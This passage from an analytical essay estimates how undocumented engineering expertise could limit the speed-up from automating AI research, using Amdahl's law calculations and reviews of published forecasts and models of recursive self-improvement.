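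Some evidence suggests that small runs can predict larger ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that four models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens had nearly identical loss curves after adjusting for size. The largest was nearly ten times the size of the smallest. An agent could compare a new run with such a curve and notice a slow deterioration earlier. But the four models did not include K2-Horizon's 375-billion-parameter flagship.

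A lab can also use small runs to compare the outcomes of different decisions. When a small model's loss jumps, the lab can copy the checkpoint, continue training one copy and roll back the other. If each comparison uses 64 GPUs for two hours, a thousand of them cost about $256,000. The agent would then learn from both outcomes, whereas engineers on a full-size run normally see only one.

Simulated faults work well for hardware. Salpekar and colleagues tested Meta's diagnosis tool by injecting about 1,500 failures into dozens of jobs, each running on hundreds of GPUs. The tool identified the right machine in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the rest. A lab could train agents the same way and also plant bugs in the code. But people can inject only the kinds of failure they have thought of, and nobody on the GPT-4.5 team would have thought of a broken sum first.

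Agents could also watch every run in the lab. An engineer sees only what happens during a shift, but copies of an agent could follow hundreds of research jobs at once and add what they see to a shared record. K2-Horizon's developers have already published logs from 58 training runs. Most of a lab's jobs are small, so watching them would teach an agent much more about common problems than about the largest runs.

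For decisions made only at full size, a lab has to learn as much as it can from its staff. It could interview them about their reasons soon after each decision. It could also ask everyone to write down a prediction before the answer is known, as the GPT-4.5 team did informally with its vote. After a few runs, the lab would know whose judgement was worth copying on which kinds of problem.

Recordings of engineers' screens and commands would capture details the engineers might not think to mention. For example, they might show that after an alarm, an engineer always opens the same three graphs and checks the temperature of one row of machines before doing anything else. An agent could learn this routine even if the engineer had never noticed it. But the lab would have to tell useful habits from pointless ones, and staff who know they are being watched may work differently. Hard decisions may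 also be rare. If a three-month run contains only two, thousands of hours of recordings will include only two examples of what the lab most wants to teach.

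## How much would this barrier slow the automation of AI research?

Undocumented expertise could greatly reduce the speed-up from automation even if only a small part of the work depends on it. Suppose a project takes researchers 100 days, and 10 of those days depend on such expertise. If agents do the rest of the work ten times as fast, it takes 9 days instead of 90. The work that depends on the expertise still takes 10 days, so the project takes 19 days and the speed-up is about 5.3 times instead of 10.

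The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*)/*s* + *f*/*u*)

Here *f* is the share of the original working time that depends on undocumented expertise, *u* is the speed-up on that share, and *s* is the speed-up on all other work.

| *f* | *s* | *u* | Time for a 100-day project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 19 days | 5.3 |
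| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 14 days | 7.1 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 37 days | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 10.9 days | 9.2 |

If *f* is 0.3 and *u* is 1, the overall speed-up cannot exceed about 3.3, however fast the agents become at everything else. If *f* is 0.1, *u* is 1 and *s* is 10, doubling the speed of the expert work helps as much as raising *s* to 22.5.

No lab has published a value for *f*. OpenAI's finding that people stepped in on more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks doesn't provide one, because it counts tasks instead of time. If someone spends five minutes helping with half of all six-hour tasks, *f* is 0.7% and the overall speed-up is still 9.4. But if the agent has to wait an hour for that person to reply, the average task takes 66 minutes instead of 36, and the speed-up falls to about 5.5, unless the agent has other work to do while it waits.

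### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies when the work happens one step after another. In practice, agents can prepare the next experiment while an engineer decides what to do about the current one. If the next experiment doesn't depend on that decision, the expert work adds less time than the formula gives.

If agents take over most of the coding, the engineers who did it could also move to the slow part, run management, which would raise *u*. Many of them won't have the necessary expertise, though, and teaching them takes up the experts' time. Agents may shorten the training. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of new data scientists on its infrastructure team, who give Claude Code the whole codebase to become productive quickly.

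Compute may be the tighter limit. Suppose that 30 of the 100 days are spent waiting for experiments that agents can't speed up, 10 days' work depends on undocumented expertise and goes no faster, and agents do the other 60 days' work ten times as fast. The project then takes 46 days, a speed-up of 2.2. If the agents had all the missing expertise, it would take 37 days, a speed-up of 2.7. The barrier therefore reduces the speed-up by a fifth, compared with almost half in the example without the wait for experiments.

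### An estimate in months

Some forecasters treat the barrier as something that delays automation, rather than something that permanently keeps a share of the work from being automated. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do all the coding the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, while running 30 agents for every human research engineer.

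One of their methods starts from agents that do extremely well on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which human experts worked for up to eight hours. The forecasters then estimate how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each remaining gap between such agents and a superhuman coder. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Gap (median estimate, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
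|---|---|---|---|
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects inside a leading lab | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| All seven gaps, adding the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The gap for a lab's exact projects is the closest match to this barrier, and all three estimates of it are under three months, or 1–4% of the total. Adding the gaps for large codebases and interacting projects brings it to about 5 months for Jurkovic, 6 for Lifland and 15 for FutureSearch. These figures are rough because medians don't strictly add up and the ranges are wide. Lifland's 80% range for codebases alone runs from two weeks to a year and a half.

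The forecasters give only brief reasons for their low estimates. Jurkovic thinks that fine-tuning a model for a company's internal tasks isn't difficult and that the model's general ability matters more. He also expects agents to perform best on work related to AI research. Lifland says only that the lab-specific gap feels a little harder to close than the one for interacting projects. FutureSearch expects agents that have closed the earlier gaps to close this one easily.

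For codebases, Lifland reasoned mainly from the number of lines an agent would have to read and change. FutureSearch replied that there were few data points, that an agent might need to understand a million lines, and that training data that complex could be very hard to generate. Neither argument covers knowledge that isn't in the code.

Some of that knowledge may instead fall under the gap for vague goals and missing tests, where the estimates are much larger. FutureSearch attributes this gap partly to the need to understand what dozens of colleagues want when their preferences are unclear and keep changing. But the gap also covers the general difficulty of working without feedback, so only part of it reflects undocumented expertise. The forecast's definition of a superhuman coder covers implementing experiments but not deciding which ones matter, so its estimates mostly leave out the judgement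 needed to rescue a frontier-scale run.

In May 2025 Lifland moved his median date under this method from December 2028 to March 2030. He lists changes to diminishing returns to research and to the growth of staff and compute, but none to the estimates for codebases or lab-specific work. In December the forecasters announced a replacement model, warned that the old one had relied heavily on intuition, and disclosed a programming error that had shifted its median by about nine months. That shift was larger than either author's combined estimate for the three software gaps.

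GPT-6 Astra's high score on OpenAI's internal debugging test is consistent with AI lacking only a little lab-specific expertise, but OpenAI may have trained Astra on the company's own code.

### If AI already had the expertise

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The researchers thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. One expected three years of progress to take two years, while another expected 60 years of progress to take three. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run.

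The interviews give some idea of how much the barrier could matter once agents have sped up everything else, but they don't test the barrier itself, because each copy starts with all the skills of the employee it replaces. If AI labour took no time, an overall speed-up of 2 would mean that half of the original time went on things that labour can't speed up, mainly running experiments, while a speed-up of 20 would mean that only a twentieth did.

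If another tenth of the original time depends on expertise that the agents lack, the speed-up of 20 drops to 6.7, but the speed-up of 2 drops only to 1.7. Undocumented expertise would therefore make the most difference if compute turned out to be a weak constraint.

The researchers also disagreed widely about details. One thought experiments would go 5% faster without bugs, and two others thought they would go two to five times as fast. One suggested that AI workers would log why the company ran each experiment and what it learned, which would turn some of the undocumented expertise into private written knowledge. Forethought warns that the sample is small and that its members probably expect faster progress than most AI researchers do.

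### A weaker feedback loop

Faster research produces better AI, which can speed up research again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this loop would keep AI progress accelerating, without any growth in staff or compute, only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least 15%. The index combines many tests of AI models into one score, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

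Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual increase is 9% per point. The estimate relies on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive, during a period when the best Claude models gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, but also that the increase per point has been growing.

A fixed amount of slow work would make the 15% much harder to reach. In the project where *f* is 0.1, *s* is 10 and *u* is 1, expert work takes up 10 of the 19 days the project still needs. To raise the overall speed by another 15%, agents would have to do the rest of the work 38% faster. If *f* were 0.3, they would have to do it more than three times as fast, and a second 15% increase would be impossible.

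Cunningham and colleagues don't make this argument. They accept that a shortage of human labour could hold back the loop if agents can help with only some parts of research, but their example of what agents might lack is "taste", not undocumented expertise. Their model also treats human researchers as a single input, so it doesn't distinguish an engineer who has managed several frontier-scale runs from a new hire. They would like labs to publish staff numbers by seniority and type of work, which would help to make that distinction.

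They do describe a pattern this barrier could produce, which they call a growth spurt. Progress accelerates in the parts of the work AI can improve, then stalls because of the parts it can't. A spurt can also end because little room for improvement remains. For example, if a kernel already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, agents can make it at most twice as fast. Kernels and small experiments are among the tasks agents do best, so a lab could see impressive gains on them for a while without being able to hand its largest runs over to agents.

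The same paper notes that when agents optimise algorithms on their own, returns to extra spending may diminish quickly. Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe this with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent soon runs out of improvements within its reach. Missing knowledge about the training stack could put some improvements out of reach, but so could a lack of skill or imagination. Diminishing returns are therefore not evidence of this barrier in particular.

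In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors list reasons why an acceleration might not last. They mention shortages of data, compute and experiments, and AI abilities that turn out to be too narrow, but not undocumented expertise. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four labs to estimate how far research labour can replace compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

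*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a related model in which the strength of the self-improvement loop also depends on how well improvements carry over into the next system. The paper suggests measuring the length of each development cycle. Undocumented expertise could affect both the carry-over and the cycle length. If only a few engineers know how to fit a new method safely into a frontier-scale run, agents may produce improvements faster than the lab can use them.

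### Will the slow share shrink?

All the calculations so far keep *f* constant, but a lab would try to reduce it. Suppose *f* starts at 0.3 and halves each year, while *s* stays at 10 and *u* at 1. The overall speed-up would be 2.7 in the first year, 4.3 in the second and 6.0 in the third. Over those three years, the lab would do work that would have taken 13 years at the old pace. The equivalent figure would be 30 years with no barrier and 8 years if *f* stayed at 0.3.

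Toner and colleagues report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. They describe several ways automation might proceed, each with different implications for *f*. If AI keeps automating a larger share of the work and soon overcomes the early obstacles, *f* falls towards zero. If AI can't take over some tasks, *f* stays above zero and limits the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. One of their examples of such a task is operating data centres.

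They also describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 fits this fairly well, since older models became much easier to retrain while the next increase in scale was likely to bring new problems. If this continues, a lab could document everything its engineers know and still depend on what they learn later.

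The workshop report comes closest to addressing undocumented expertise when it discusses "messy" tasks, which have unclear goals, need a lot of context, or involve working with other people. It says that AI tests include far too few of these tasks. According to the report, evidence will probably also struggle to settle the wider disagreement in advance, because each side can explain away results it didn't predict. For example, if an agent fails on a private training stack, an optimist can blame missing documentation that the lab will soon supply, while a sceptic can dismiss a success by saying the task was unusually easy to specify.

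Labs could collect better evidence on this barrier. Each time someone helps an agent, the lab could record how long the agent waited and whether the answer existed anywhere in the lab's files. After a few months, the lab would have a direct estimate of *f*, at least for the work it already gives to agents.

### Whom does the barrier hold back?

A lab can show its agents its own code, logs and incident reports, which an outside developer using the same model doesn't have. Suppose *f* is 0.1 and *u* is 2 for the lab, *f* is 0.3 and *u* is 1 for the outsider, and *s* is 10 for both. The lab then works 7.1 times as fast as before, and the outsider 2.7 times. These values are invented to illustrate how the barrier could slow imitators more than leaders.

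Leading labs have other advantages in using AI for AI research. Toner and colleagues point out that lab staff know their own models' strengths and weaknesses, and naturally develop and test models on the kind of work they do themselves. The workshop report also suggests that training AI to do any real job well may require a lot of data from that job. Labs are well placed to collect such data on AI research. They may also keep their best models to themselves for longer, which would leave outsiders with weaker agents as well as less information.

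Someone who stole a model's weights would have a similar problem. They could run the model, but to train its successor they would need a training stack, a large cluster and people or agents who could operate them. The weights might hold some of the lab's internal knowledge, and the model could help write a new training stack from public code. With a new stack, the thief wouldn't have to work out the reasons behind the lab's old code, but would still have to discover the faults that appear only at full scale.

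The labs lose some of their advantage as know-how spreads through papers, released code and job changes. In ByteDance's comparison, the public code was slower but still usable, which suggests that slower software alone doesn't exclude anyone with enough chips.

However, the same delay would leave imitators further behind if the leader sped up. Suppose a new method takes six months to reach a lab's competitors, which puts them six months behind at today's pace. If agents made the lab's research 5.3 times as fast, the lab would make as much progress in those six months as it now makes in 32. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that an acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in capability and power.

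Automation could also change how know-how spreads. Engineers who leave troubleshooting to agents will have less know-how to take to another company. But if a lab writes everything down for its agents, those documents would be more useful to a thief than Linwei Ding's files were, and they would lower the barrier for anyone who copied them as well as for the lab.

The barrier would affect some outsiders more than others. A large competitor with its own training stack and experienced staff can give its agents its own records, so it lacks only the lessons that the leader learned first. A university usually lacks the chips for a frontier-scale run, and better documentation wouldn't change that. The barrier matters most to a newcomer with plenty of money and chips but few people who have managed such a run. If its *f* is 0.3, hiring enough experts to double the speed of the work that needs them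 raises its overall speed-up from 2.7 to 4.5. Without those hires, faster agents on the rest of the work could not raise it above 3.3.
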